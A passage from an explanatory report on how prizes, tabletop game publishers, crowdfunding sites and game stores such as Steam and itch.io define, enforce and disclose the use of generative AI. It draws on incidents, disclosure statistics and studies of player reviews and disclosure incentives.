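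At UK Games Expo the lamp-post counts as "minor editing", but the reference image is harder to classify. If the illustrator used it only to see how a sleeve folds, she did the creative work. If she copied its composition, figures and lighting, the organisers could reasonably decide that the model had carried out the central creative process, even though she painted the whole picture herself. The policy doesn't specify how closely an artist may follow a generated reference. Bandcamp's wording leaves a similar gap, although a hand-painted copy is hard to describe as "generated".

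Using AI to remove the lamp-post breaks the Comic-Con rule because the software has to invent the wall behind it, so AI has created part of the picture. She could have used an ordinary editing tool to copy a nearby patch of wall over the lamp-post, got nearly the same result and broken no rule. SFWA's *Emerging Tech Resources*, a committee's guide to kinds of AI use, is just as strict about images. The committee counts a picture as AI-generated if an AI tool created any of it, even when added to substantial original work. The coordinator would have to decide whether Comic-Con objects to the reference image.

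The first three wordings allow the writer's research because the chatbot's words do not appear in the story. The Nebula rule is unclear because research may or may not be part of "the writing process". The February guidance accepts database searches but does not mention chatbots, so the writer cannot be sure that he may ask one for a date. The SFWA committee treats research by AI as a form of planning, and says its place in "no AI" declarations is "under active discussion".

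Whether a grammar check breaks the rule depends largely on the software and on which suggestions the writer accepts. A checker that applies fixed rules is acceptable. One that runs on a language model breaks the literal Nebula rule, but the committee sees no problem with AI proofreading of spelling, grammar and punctuation. If the writer accepts a sentence the program has rewritten, the text becomes "AI-edited", which disqualifies it. Because one program may do all of this, the writer would have to remember which suggestions were accepted.

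The committee's categories can also disadvantage people who write in a second language. Text translated by an AI tool counts as AI-generated, even if a person wrote every word of the original. Dictation software also uses machine learning, but the committee does not count its output as AI-generated, because the speaker chose the words.

### Strict wording or a threshold

A rule against any use is easy to remember and leaves little to negotiate. Terribleminds' *My Open Letter to That Open Letter About AI in Writing* (2025) raises the concern that reasonable-sounding questions about small uses are usually a "Trojan horse" for larger exceptions. A strict rule is easier to justify for a prize than for a store. As Sanford argued, a ballot has few places, so a partly generated finalist shuts out a human-made one. A store can always list another product.

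A strict rule mainly harms scrupulous people. Under a literal reading of the Nebula rule, a novelist who admits to using an AI grammar checker could lose a nomination, while one who generates a chapter and denies it could keep theirs. Rule-makers can protect the first novelist by exempting routine tools, as SFWA did in its guidance, but exemptions make a strict rule partly a threshold rule. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, openly uses a threshold when it certifies books as human-authored. According to SFWA, the Guild tolerates AI use that is *de minimis*, or too small to matter.

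A threshold is fairer to people who use AI for minor tasks, but they may not find out what "significant" means until an organiser applies it to them. Strict wording also leaves some discretion, since a Comic-Con coordinator has to decide what "partially" covers. An appeal like the one SFWA offers is useful under either kind of rule.

The right threshold also depends on why the community objects to AI. If members care about who made the work, a rule-maker can ignore AI use in research and proofreading and look only at the finished text or picture. Some members object instead to how companies built the models. SFWA's survey included the answer that writers cannot use AI ethically, because developers relied on piracy and the technology harms the environment and marginalised people. Someone who holds that view has no reason to excuse the use of a chatbot just because none of its text appears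 in the finished work.

Lists of permitted and forbidden uses seem to help creators more than the choice of "substantial" or "significant" in a rule. BackerKit's list settled the lamp-post and grammar-check cases, and SFWA's settled ordinary spellchecking, though not research. But lists go out of date. SFWA's committee planned to launch a database in August 2026 covering the AI features in common word processors, browsers, search engines and grammar checkers. It will rely on users to report changes, because software companies regularly add features with little warning.

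## Contracts and licences: tabletop game publishers and their marketplaces

Publishers of tabletop games have an easier job than a prize committee, because they commission the work and can define AI use in the contract before the artist starts. A role-playing rulebook can contain hundreds of illustrations, mostly by freelancers who work at home with their own software. The publisher cannot watch them work, so it asks for a warranty, in which the artist promises as part of the contract that a person made the work. If the promise is false, the artist has broken the contract, and the publisher can usually withhold payment or claim its losses.

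A warranty spares the publisher from investigating every picture, but it does not show whether the promise is true, and it binds only the person who signed it. Art directors do some of the checking, because they commonly approve sketches before the artist finishes a piece and may notice if a finished picture arrives with no earlier versions.

Many publishers also let fans sell their own adventures and rules supplements. Fans need a licence to use the publisher's characters and settings, and the publisher can make human authorship a condition of that licence. Modiphius, for example, forbids AI-generated material in its fan programme, World Builders, according to Geek Native.

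### Chaosium and Paizo

Chaosium, which publishes the horror game *Call of Cthulhu*, changed its art contracts early. Chancey (2023), in *Chaosium Says No To AI Art In Upcoming Releases*, reported in January of that year that all art had to come from a human "who can vouch that they created the piece". The artist also had to promise not to have adapted anyone else's work without a licence, which gives Chaosium some protection if another artist complains of copying. The clause Chancey quotes covers only art, but by early 2026 Chaosium's contracts also excluded AI-generated text, according to Geek Native's list of industry policies.

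Paizo, the publisher of the role-playing games *Pathfinder* and *Starfinder*, followed in March 2023. It promised that within days it would add a contract clause requiring all work submitted for publication to be made by a human. It also barred AI-generated content from Pathfinder Infinite and Starfinder Infinite, where fans sell their own material for the two games. Paizo did not explain how it would check either kind of work. It cited the unsettled ethics and law of AI and made the promise "for the foreseeable future", which left it room to change the policy if those questions were resolved.

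It had not done so by November 2026. *We are unprepared to contend with AI in tabletop* (Carter, 2026) reports a company representative's assurance that every artist's contract rules out AI.

Paizo was responding to complaints about *Feybound*, a *Pathfinder* book released on 4 November. Six days later, a Reddit user listed oddities in seven small pictures of rooms and buildings, including chairs with missing legs and horses packed too closely together. Girdwood (2026) reports in *Pathfinder publisher Paizo defends Feybound artist against Reddit AI accusations* that the art director investigated and the artist denied using AI. Paizo stood by the artist and declined to name them, probably to protect them from harassment.

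Three graphic designers told Carter that software problems and human error could explain most of the oddities, but not all of them. They thought someone might also have used Photoshop's generative fill. Paizo's contract, as the representative described it, seems to forbid using that tool even for a detail as small as a chair leg, whereas BackerKit allows it. An artist who works for several clients would have to remember which tools each one permits.

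The art director also told Carter that Paizo had previously "caught artists using AI and responded appropriately". This is rare public evidence that a publisher's staff find breaches themselves, although Paizo did not say how many artists it had caught or how it had responded.

Paizo pointed out that the *Feybound* artist had done a lot of work for the company over the years. That record is somewhat reassuring, but Wizards of the Coast had the same reason to trust an illustrator who turned out to have used AI.

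### Wizards of the Coast

Wizards of the Coast, a subsidiary of the toy company Hasbro, publishes *Dungeons & Dragons* (D&D) and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. In August 2023 it was about to release *Bigby Presents: Glory of the Giants*, a book of monsters and lore. Fans asked on social media whether a person had drawn one of its illustrations, a strange-looking giant with an axe.

The illustrator had worked with the company for nearly a decade. GeekWire reported that he had used AI to "polish" several illustrations. D&D Beyond, the franchise's online service, said it did not learn of his AI use until 5 August, ten days before the release date (O'Brien, 2023, *D&D fans turned off by A.I.-generated art*).

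The illustrator may not have broken any written rule. D&D Beyond said it would update its guidelines "to make clear" that artists must not use AI image generation in their creative process, which suggests the existing guidelines were unclear. It announced that he would not use AI for Wizards in future, but did not announce that it was dropping him.

By early October, Wizards had replaced his pictures in the digital edition with work by six other artists and removed his name from the credits, EN World reported. Wizards did not announce the changes. It was presumably too late to change the printed books, which were due in shops soon after the discovery. A breach found that late is much harder for a publisher of physical books to repair than one found in a sketch.

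In December 2023, Wizards restated its rule in somewhat different words. D&D Beyond's *Updated Statement on AI* bars contributors from using generative tools "to create final D&D products". Wizards published the same rule for *Magic* on 19 December, according to Gizmodo.

The word "final" may matter a lot. An illustrator who generates a reference image and paints from it has used AI in the creative process, which the August wording forbids, but has arguably not used it to create the final product. Wizards said in December that its guidelines "remain the same", so it may not have intended any difference. Outsiders cannot check, because the artist handbooks that contain the full rules are private.

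The January 2024 breach was a promotional image that Wizards posted for *Ravnica Remastered*, a set of *Magic* cards. Players suspected that parts of it were AI-generated. The company's social media staff denied this for three days before admitting that an outside vendor had made the image with AI, according to MTG Wiki's *Generative AI*. The artist Dave Rapoza announced that he was "done working for Wizards of the Coast".

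In *An Update on Generative AI Tools and Magic*, Wizards of the Coast thanked its "diligent community" for pointing out the problem and promised to change how it worked with marketing vendors. Its published rule had covered people who made *Magic* products, so the image, an advertisement, did not clearly break it. But players had understood the rule as a promise about everything with the *Magic* name on it. The denials made this worse, and it is not clear what the social media staff had checked before they vouched for a picture that someone outside the company had made.

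Wizards of the Coast later explained in its *Generative AI art FAQ* that staff investigate suspect art by gathering public and private reports, examining the art again, rerunning their software tools and talking to the artist. In June 2024 the company added that it was paying for a pilot with the firm Artistree to develop its own detector. It wanted to keep a person involved in each decision because such tools were new.

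Wizards usually does not announce the result. It says it may not respond to an accusation because it found no AI, reached no conclusion, wanted to protect someone's privacy, or quietly stopped working with the artist. This is considerate to artists, especially those whom fans have wrongly accused, but a fan who reports a picture and hears nothing cannot tell whether Wizards cleared the artist or dropped them.

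Wizards' published ban on AI in final products still stood in 2026. Early that year, Geek Native listed the company as forbidding AI in marketing materials too. That is firmer than its January 2024 statement, which said only that its "aim" was to favour human-made art. The policy applies only to D&D and *Magic*, and Wizards says that Hasbro's other brands, such as *Trivial Pursuit*, may make different choices.

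Some of the company's employees doubt its commitment. On 6 October 2026, the teams that make D&D and *Magic* announced they were joining a union, United Wizards of the Coast, as GamesRadar+'s *D&D and Magic The Gathering developers unionize* reported. In its petition, *Stand with Dungeons & Dragons and Magic Workers Forming a Union!*, the union alleges that leadership "has pushed for adoption of LLMs and generative AI" against the teams' wishes and asks for a "robust and enforceable AI policy".

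*United Wizards of the Coast calls out Hasbro CEO* (Carter, 2026) reports that Wizards refused to recognise the union voluntarily and that a vote opened on 10 November. The petition does not specify what managers wanted staff to use AI for, so it is not evidence that any finished product broke the rule. But it shows a gap in enforcement, because a freelancer's contract lets the publisher hold the artist to a ban on AI but gives the artist no obvious way to hold the publisher to it. Wizards can rewrite its handbooks whenever it likes, though a union agreement with an AI clause could give employees some power to stop such changes.

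### DriveThruRPG and Dungeon Masters Guild

Wizards' AI rule for its own artists is stricter than the one for fans who sell D&D material. Fans can sell their work on Dungeon Masters Guild, an online store that the company OneBookShelf set up with Wizards. The store's licence lets them use official D&D settings and characters in adventures they write and sell. OneBookShelf also ran DriveThruRPG, the largest digital marketplace for role-playing games, and applied the same AI policy to both stores.

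The stores introduced the rule in two stages in July 2023, Wargamer reported. From 24 July, sellers had to tag any product containing AI art so that customers could filter it out of their searches. The stores banned products made solely of AI art. A week later they also banned commercial work "primarily written by AI language generators".

OneBookShelf's policy allows AI illustrations if the product is tagged, but bans products whose text is mostly written by AI, even if their pictures are painted by hand. The company may have been thinking of amateur authors, who can write an adventure for nothing but would have to pay an illustrator. Being strict about text would also make sense because customers mainly buy an adventure for its writing.

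Paizo's rule prevents fans from selling an AI-illustrated adventure for *Pathfinder*, but they could sell one for D&D, even though D&D's publisher forbids its own artists to use AI.

The ban on products made up only of AI art probably affects more books than it seems to. Small publishers often buy packs of ready-made illustrations from such stores because they cannot afford to commission any. If a seller fills a pack with generated pictures, they can end up in dozens of books whose publishers may not know the art is AI-generated.

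Wargamer does not describe any inspection of uploads, so the tags presumably depend on sellers being honest. OneBookShelf admitted to "enforcement challenges" with the text ban, which would require staff to judge whether a model wrote most of a document or only some of it. The ban was still in place in early 2026, when Geek Native included DriveThruRPG in its list, but neither outlet mentions a product that the stores had removed. The tag needs less policing than the rest of the policy because customers who dislike AI art can use it without waiting for a ruling, but it doesn't help them when sellers leave it off.

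### Crowdfunding

On a crowdfunding site, people pay for a game before it exists, so the site has to apply its AI rule to the creator's plan. The creator may change that plan after the money arrives.

Kickstarter requires creators to disclose their use of AI so that backers can decide for themselves, and many backers don't mind. Wise Wizard Games raised more than $120,000 there in October 2024 for *Draconis 8*, a card game with AI-generated art. The company told BoardGameWire (2024) that it could not have produced so many different pictures without AI. It also said its method differed from only typing prompts, because a professional artist drew pictures by hand and fed them into the image generators.

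BackerKit reviews projects before launch to enforce its ban. Its Trust & Safety team can ask a creator to help verify that the work meets the guidelines, and can reject the project temporarily or permanently. If BackerKit learns of a breach after launch, it may remove the content, suspend the project or take it down. The company presents the ban as lasting only until some system can guarantee permission and payment for the people whose work trained the models. It also links creators to directories of illustrators they could hire instead.

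In a 2026 dispute on Kickstarter, a publisher turned to AI long after its campaign had ended. Backers had pledged $15,228 for *To Insanity and Beyond*, three books of adventures for the science fiction game *Mothership*, with delivery planned for September 2024. By October 2024 the writer and the project lead had left. On 21 September 2026 the publisher, Bite-Sized Gaming, announced that the books would use its own game system instead of *Mothership*, with new art and extensive use of AI. It told backers that this complied with Kickstarter's policies and that it would not refund anyone who disliked it.

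Backers filled the comments with demands for refunds and urged each other to report the project. Three days later the publisher posted an update titled "Looks like we did misread the room" and offered refunds to all backers who asked through Kickstarter. *Years-late RPG adventure project embraces AI, is forced to refund angry backers* (Carter, 2026) was published that same day, too early to establish how many people were paid.

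Carter concludes that the publisher broke none of Kickstarter's terms, although the spirit of the AI policy called for a clear explanation on the project's front page. Kickstarter's questions help people decide whether to pledge, but these backers had pledged years earlier. They also had complaints besides AI, since the books were two years late and no longer for the game they had chosen. It is hard to tell whether AI art alone would have led to a refund.

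A ban like BackerKit's would have given these backers clearer grounds for complaint, but it might not have got their money back. The penalties BackerKit lists apply to the project and its page. Taking down a page is a serious threat while a creator is still collecting pledges, but a much weaker one two years after the creator has been paid.

Tuesday Knight Games, the company behind *Mothership*, had more power over the project than the backers did. Its co-owner Sean McCoy told Carter that it had stopped working with Bite-Sized Gaming's parent company in 2024 because of how that company treated other publishers. Tuesday Knight warned designers away and refused to issue further *Mothership* licences. A publisher could respond in the same way to a fan or partner who breaks an AI rule, though this quarrel was not about AI. McCoy added that products already approved could keep the licence, so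 this power too applies mostly to future work.

The main argument for using AI art is financial. The core rulebook of *Gates of Krystalia*, an anime-inspired role-playing game released in August 2024, has more than 800 illustrations, some of them made with AI. Its co-founder, Alberto Dianin, said that the studio could not afford hundreds of professional illustrations at the start and would have had to abandon the game without AI. The studio has since used the income from three Kickstarter campaigns to commission over 200 pictures from human artists.

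The studio now plans a BackerKit campaign in early 2027 to replace the rest, if at least 3,500 people follow the project first. *Controversial anime TTRPG Gates of Krystalia passes 1,000 BackerKit followers* (Girdwood, 2026) reports that it had 1,038 followers in late November. Dianin presents the campaign as a test of whether critics of AI art will pay for the alternative. The test is not very fair, because people who objected to the original book may not want to give its publisher more money. Still, if Dianin is right that the game could not have existed without AI, those artists might have lost their 200 commissions under a strict ban from the start. He does not mention the option of publishing a book with far fewer pictures.

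### How AI gets past a contract

A warranty works best when the publisher deals directly with the person who makes the picture. The *Ravnica Remastered* image came from a vendor, so Wizards was relying on the vendor to control its designers. Warranties are even harder to rely on for stock pictures, because the buyer may not know who made them. Publishers can require vendors to get the same warranty from everyone they hire, but it is difficult to check when several companies are involved.

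Marketing departments are also a weak point, because they often buy images separately from the people who make the games, and to tighter deadlines. In 2023, the German games fair Essen Spiel had the illustrator Michael Menzel design its mascot but used AI-generated art in its app and on its posters and tickets. According to EN World, its parent company said the mascot and the marketing campaign had nothing to do with each other. The explanation is believable, but visitors are unlikely to care which part of the organisation ordered the art.

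Generative features in ordinary software cause problems even when the publisher knows the artist well. Wizards acknowledged both in January 2024 and in its FAQ that these features were becoming standard in programs like Photoshop. The *Glory of the Giants* illustrator described his use of AI as polishing, and an artist who thinks of it that way could sign a warranty in good faith and still break it. A contract that lists the forbidden features would make that mistake less likely.

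Fans found both of the Wizards breaches, as artists on Instagram did with Tor's Ilona Andrews cover. An art director may have a few minutes for each picture, while thousands of customers can study it for as long as they like, and some enjoy the search. But fans probably catch a smaller share of breaches than the public cases suggest, because when staff catch an artist at the sketch stage, the publisher can reject the picture and hire someone else next time, and customers never hear about it.

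## Disclosure on video game stores

Valve owns Steam, a PC game store that sells games by thousands of outside developers. About 14,000 games came out there in 2023, according to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*, and more than 30,000 had come out in 2026 by early December. A tabletop art director can ask a freelancer for sketches, but Valve could hardly do that for every picture and voice in so many games. It relies on developers to declare their AI use, which makes Steam the largest test of self-declaration so far.

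### From refusals to a disclosure rule

In 2023 Valve rejected some games with AI-generated content. One anonymous developer reported on Reddit that they had submitted a game with a few obviously AI-generated assets. According to PC Gamer's *Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam*, Valve replied that it could not ship games if the developer lacked "all of the necessary rights". The developer took this to mean that Valve no longer accepted AI content.

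The FPS Review's *Valve Responds to Reports of AI-Generated Content Being Banned from Steam* reported Valve's concern that AI can make it harder for developers to show that they have sufficient rights to their images, text and music. Valve said it did not object to the tools themselves. Developers can produce a contract with an illustrator they hired, but they cannot easily show that the people whose work trained an image generator agreed to that use.

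Valve changed its policy in January 2024 so that it could release most games that use AI. Developers already had to complete a survey about violence, sex and other sensitive content before release, and Valve added a section on AI. In its *Content Survey* documentation, Valve divides AI content into two kinds. Pre-generated content is anything developers made with AI tools during development. Live-generated content is anything an AI model produces during play, such as the replies of a chatbot-based character.

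Valve cannot review live-generated content before it approves a game, as it can with pre-generated pictures, so developers who use live generation must also describe the guardrails that stop the model from producing anything illegal. Valve does not accept adult-only games that generate sexual content live, because it considers the legal risk and the risk to customers too high.

For pre-generated content, Valve previously asked some developers to prove their rights. It now relies mostly on their promise, in the distribution contract, that a game contains nothing illegal or infringing, much as a tabletop publisher relies on a freelance illustrator's warranty. Valve also promised to show customers much of each disclosure on the game's store page, as GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024) reported.

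### The 2026 revision

Valve narrowed the rule in January 2026. The newsletter GameDiscoverCo noticed that the form now covered AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. AI-generated marketing material must still be disclosed. Valve added that it was not asking about "efficiency gains" from AI tools in modern development software, so a studio need not declare that its marketing staff used ChatGPT to make a spreadsheet.

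GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the form's examples of content developers must declare, including artwork, sound, narrative and localisation (translating a game for other countries). Developers answer yes or no, and there is no minimum amount, so a game with one generated painting on a tavern wall needs a disclosure, as does a game whose art is all generated. Customers have to read the developer's description to tell the two apart.

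It is unclear whether the disclosure rules cover AI-generated code. The new form does not list code among its examples, but in March 2026 Valve's public documentation still gave "art/code/sound" as examples of pre-generated content. If a chatbot writes the combat system, the code ships with the game, although players experience only its effects. Some developers disclose such code anyway. By early December 2026, about 14% of the games with a disclosure mentioned code, according to *AI Disclosures*, a count by the game recommendation site We Love It.

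### How Valve checks declarations

Before release, Valve's staff compare the survey answers with the game and its store page. This should catch an undisclosed nude scene, because the reviewer can see it. It works less well for AI, since a reviewer may not recognise a generated portrait as one. Once Valve has approved a game, the developer must contact Steam Support to change the survey, so a studio that adds generated art in a later update has to request the change itself.

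In 2024 Valve added a tool that lets players report illegal content from within games that generate AI content live. Valve did not design it for reporting undisclosed AI art, so a player who thinks a developer has used AI art without declaring it has to use Steam's general reports, which cover "legal violations or other problems". Valve says that its staff assess those reports regularly and that checking a few boxes is not enough to get a game taken down.

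Developers who break the AI rules risk removal from Steam or legal action by Valve, according to *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, a 2024 interview published by the Swedish patent office (PRV). Valve's survey documentation does not specify a penalty for failing to disclose AI use, so developers cannot easily predict the consequences of a false answer.

### How many games disclose AI

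The independent database *Steam games with AI disclosures*, from GaugeDB, covers almost every released game with a public store page. These were its figures in early December 2026.

| Release year | Games with an AI disclosure | Share of games checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 1,892 | 11.2% |
| 2025 | 3,891 | 20.1% |
| 2026 to date | 12,611 | 41.0% |

Games that disclose AI use account for about three-quarters of the growth in releases since 2025. The number of games without a disclosure also rose, from about 15,500 to 18,100, so AI games have so far added to the total supply more than they have replaced other games.

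CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reported a Reddit user's separate count of some 63,600 Steam games released since January 2024. In that count, the share of new releases with AI disclosures rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026.

Most of these games have very small audiences. Matsumoto (松本, 2026), in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, gives the Reddit user's breakdown for games released in 2026. Of those with fewer than ten customer reviews, 47% disclosed AI, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000. People who play only popular games will therefore see far fewer disclosures than the totals suggest. Art was the most common use, at 63% of the games that disclosed AI. Another 8% had used AI only on the store page.

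The exact percentages depend on what people count. For 2025, the Reddit user's figure was 24.0% and GaugeDB's was 20.1%. GaugeDB leaves out 9,368 games whose pages it cannot read, many of them adults-only, which may explain some of the difference. *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos have a generative AI disclosure* (Washenko, 2026) reports a share of about a fifth at the June 2026 event, where developers offered free demos of upcoming games.

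These figures count disclosures, so they miss games whose developers used AI without disclosing it. Developers can also add a disclosure after release, which is why 163 games from 2023 have one even though the rule began in 2024. Valve's narrower wording has also changed what a disclosure means. Other things being equal, that change should have reduced the number in 2026, so it cannot explain the rise.

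The figures do not measure compliance either, because nobody knows how many games should have a disclosure. Suppose 50 of 100 new games have one. If 55 of the 100 used AI in a way that Valve asks about, about nine in ten of their developers obeyed the rule, but if 90 did, only a little more than half obeyed it. The growth since 2024 could come from wider use of AI, greater honesty, a surge of tiny games whose makers have little to lose by admitting they used AI, or all three.

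Customers may learn little even from an honest disclosure. About 6% of the games counted in *We Love It* disclose AI without naming a specific use. An earlier study of 584 disclosures on games from 2024 found that they ranged from a single vague phrase to detailed explanations.

### What player reviews can and cannot show

Developers worry that disclosing AI use will turn players against their game. Several studies published in 2026 looked for signs of this in Steam reviews, in which players recommend a game or advise against it.

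The largest study, *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026), covers 508,192 reviews in English. About a third were of 5,970 games that disclosed generative AI. The rest were of 5,186 games that players had tagged "procedural generation", an older technique in which a program builds levels or whole worlds from rules that designers wrote. Reviewers recommended the procedural games 86.3% of the time and the AI games 68.4%.

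Bazzaz and Cooper chose procedural games as the comparison because players have come to accept that kind of automation. The gap of almost 18 points is therefore between AI games and procedural games, not between games with and without an AI disclosure. The AI games were more often free, and the paid ones were cheaper on average. Reviewers had played the AI games for a median of about two and a half hours, compared with six for the procedural games. The AI games still did worse after Bazzaz and Cooper adjusted for playing time, whether a game was free and whether it was in early access (on sale while unfinished). They could not adjust for the developers' skill or finances.

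Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI. About half of those reviewers recommended the game, much lower than the overall rate, but leaving them out would raise that rate by only about one point. Most of the gap must come from reviewers who did not mention AI. Some of them may have disliked generated art without recognising it, while others may have played a bad game.

The researchers also read 600 reviews that discussed AI, favouring negative ones because they tend to be more specific. The most common complaint was that AI content looked careless. A few players enjoyed a game but advised against it to discourage other studios from using AI. Some accepted AI when it gave them something new to play with, such as characters who could hold a conversation. A small number criticised developers for not using AI to fix a clumsy translation.

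Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, compared games with and without a disclosure more directly. They collected 50,153 reviews of 602 games from similar categories, leaving out games with very many or very few reviews. They then searched the negative reviews for words such as "AI-generated", "stolen" and "soulless", using only games with at least 30 negative reviews, which left 70 games with a disclosure and 19 without.

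The rate of such words was about 22% for games with a disclosure and 17% for games without one. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 3 points lower to 13 points higher for games with a disclosure, so the true difference could be zero. Players also call games lazy or soulless for reasons unrelated to AI, which probably explains the fairly high rate for games without a disclosure. Wiesinger and colleagues describe the result as an association and make no claim about causes.

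Choosing the wrong games for comparison can by itself create a large gap in review scores. In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) reused Wiesinger's published lists of games. The median game that disclosed AI had 85.9% positive reviews, and the median game without a disclosure had 97.8%. But every game in the second group was above 80%, which is far from typical of Steam, and they warn against reading the gap as an effect of disclosure. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI planning tools to game developers, but the warning is sound. The Reddit user's broader count found a smaller gap. Among 2026 releases with at least 50 reviews, games with a disclosure averaged 77% positive reviews and games without one averaged 83%.

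Even a well-matched comparison of reviews would not show that disclosures reduce sales. A studio with little money is more likely to generate its art and also more likely to release a game with bugs, and players may mark the game down for the bugs. They may also dislike the generated art itself, in which case removing the disclosure would not help. Reviews also leave out people who read the disclosure and decide not to buy. If those are the people who most dislike AI, a game could lose sales while its reviews improve.

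Valve could measure the effect on sales by showing the disclosure to a random half of visitors and comparing how many in each half bought the game. Researchers could also follow the sales of games that added a disclosure after release, though they would have to allow for the usual decline in sales over time. Games with a disclosure can still succeed. By one estimate that Madanamootoo and Alla cite, these games, which include *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, had earned about $660 million in total by late 2025.

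### When hiding AI use pays

A developer who expects disclosure to reduce sales has a reason not to disclose AI use. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of that choice for platforms such as YouTube, where creators earn more when people value their work more highly. In the model, the platform requires creators to disclose AI use, runs an imperfect detector and penalises those it catches hiding it.

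In the model, a piece of AI-made work is worth *v* to an audience that does not know how its creator made it. Human-made work is worth 1. If the creator discloses AI, the audience values the work at only a fraction *f* of *v*. If the creator hides it, the platform finds out with probability *β*. The audience then applies the same discount and a further one, *k*, for the loss of trust, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. Production costs are the same either way, so a creator who has decided to use AI does better by being honest when

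*f v* > (1 − *β*) *v* + *β* (*f k v* − *p*)

The left side is what an honest creator earns before the platform takes its commission. The right side is the average result of hiding AI use, where the creator gets the full value if nobody notices, or the reduced value and a penalty if the platform does.

In an example Wu and colleagues use to illustrate some of their results, undisclosed AI use is detected 60% of the time, and the resulting loss of trust leaves 80% of the work's value. If AI-made work is as good as human work and there is no penalty, only creators whose audience would keep at least 77% of its regard for labelled work have a reason to disclose. A penalty worth a fifth of the work's value lowers that threshold to 54%. Creators with tolerant audiences therefore disclose first, and those with the least tolerant audiences need the largest penalties.

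While AI-made work is poor, a platform earns the most by penalizing undisclosed AI use heavily enough to stop creators from hiding it. As the work gets better, a moderate penalty brings in more revenue, and eventually the platform earns the most with no penalty. Requiring disclosure always makes AI use more visible, but it also always reduces creators' total profit, even when the platform gains.

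Wu and colleagues assume that a creator whom the detector wrongly flags can appeal successfully at no cost, which many accused artists would dispute. They also assume that the platform detects AI use more than half the time, but a store that relies on declarations and player complaints may detect it far less often.

The less likely developers are to be caught without a label, the larger the potential loss must be to make disclosure the better financial choice. Suppose a label would cost a developer $2,000 in sales, and the chance of being caught without one is 10%. If being caught would cost $20,000 in total, including refunds, lost sales and damage to the developer's reputation, the average cost of hiding is 10% of $20,000, or $2,000, so the two choices are equally good. Disclosure is better only if the total loss would exceed $20,000. With a 50% chance of being caught, that threshold falls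 to $4,000.

Removing a game from the store costs its developer at most the game's remaining sales. If removal is the only penalty, a developer can expect to earn more by disclosing AI use when the chance of being caught is greater than the share of sales that the label would take away. The penalty also shrinks the later the store finds out, since a developer caught a year after release may already have made most of the money.

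Developers can also lose awards and trust. The Indie Game Awards withdrew prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* over its use of generative AI. Bazzaz and Cooper cite a series of thirteen experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person admitted to using AI, and even less if someone else revealed it. A studio that plans to make more games has more reason to fear exposure than someone who releases a single game under a throwaway name.

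Developers can also understate their AI use, which is probably safer than denying it. Bazzaz and Cooper quote a developer who admitted only to generating pictures as references and inspiration, but a reviewer had found hands with three fingers in the game. Another reviewer used archived copies of a store page to disprove a developer's claim to have always disclosed AI use. Players who do this can hurt developers who make false disclosures, but they need visible evidence, and competent AI art contains less and less of it.

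### Tim Sweeney and the developers who want labels

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which runs a rival store to Steam, argued in 2025 that AI disclosures "make no sense" for game stores because AI would soon be part of nearly all game production. In June 2026 he called Valve's rule "really irresponsible", complaining that developers must attach a "Scarlet Letter of AI" to their product and that this makes it much harder for them to succeed (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*).

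Sweeney's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If nearly every game uses AI, nearly every game will have a disclosure, and no developer will stand out for having one. A disclosure can do serious harm only while many customers care about AI and many games don't use it, but customers' concern about AI is a reason to tell them which games use it.

His complaint is stronger when applied to honest developers. Someone who discloses a generated translation may lose sales to a competitor who generated far more and disclosed none of it. Bazzaz and Cooper attribute Valve's 2026 revision to the backlash against the rule. The revision helps a little by exempting developers who use AI only behind the scenes, but it doesn't stop competitors from lying about their use.

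Many developers nevertheless want disclosure. The composer Joris de Man and the game developer Mike Bithell are among those who think players should be told, according to the Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Others made the same case in GamesRadar+'s *Steam's required AI disclosure is the right move*. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think* reports that 88.4% of games industry workers surveyed by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz thought Valve should force developers to declare any generative AI use, which would be a broader rule than its present one.

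Like developers on the other side, these workers have money at stake. An illustrator who competes with image generators gains if customers can see which games used them, though that does not make the argument for telling customers wrong. In another 2026 survey of more than 2,300 games professionals, which Madanamootoo and Alla cite, 52% thought generative AI was bad for the industry, up from 18% two years earlier.

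### Tags and filters on Steam and itch.io

A disclosure on Steam is a passage of text on a game's store page, and customers have to open the page to read it. The art site Pixiv lets users hide AI work from search results, but Steam has no such setting for games. In October 2026, Steam users browsing Next Fest demos asked for one. A programmer had already released a browser extension in February to make the disclosures easier to see. Matsumoto reports that Valve's staff told developers in South Korea that Valve knew about low-quality games at the festival, but would rather improve the shopping experience than restrict who can sell games.

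itch.io, an open marketplace popular with hobbyists and small studios, turns the declaration into a tag. Since late 2024 it has asked creators whether a project contains generative AI output, and it tags the project "AI Generated" or "No AI" according to the answer. Shoppers can browse by these tags, so they can use the information before they open a page. Creators also get something for avoiding AI, since the "No AI" tag may attract customers who are looking for it. On Steam, a game made without AI just has an empty space where the disclosure would be.

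Itch.io makes the declaration compulsory for people who sell assets, the ready-made pictures, sounds and other parts for games. This is sensible because a developer who buys an untagged pack of generated sprites could use them in a Steam game and answer Valve's survey wrongly in good faith, just as a small tabletop publisher can with stock illustrations. But itch.io also depends on sellers to answer truthfully, and a false "No AI" tag misleads customers more than a missing disclosure does.

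On 1 November 2026, itch.io announced that the number of game pages people created each day had doubled in two months. Its graph showed a rise from about 3,000 in early August to about 6,000 at the end of October. Downloads and purchases had not doubled. When someone asked why page creation had risen, itch.io's account told them to guess, and many users assumed the cause was AI.

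## Labels, filters and bans on art, craft and music platforms

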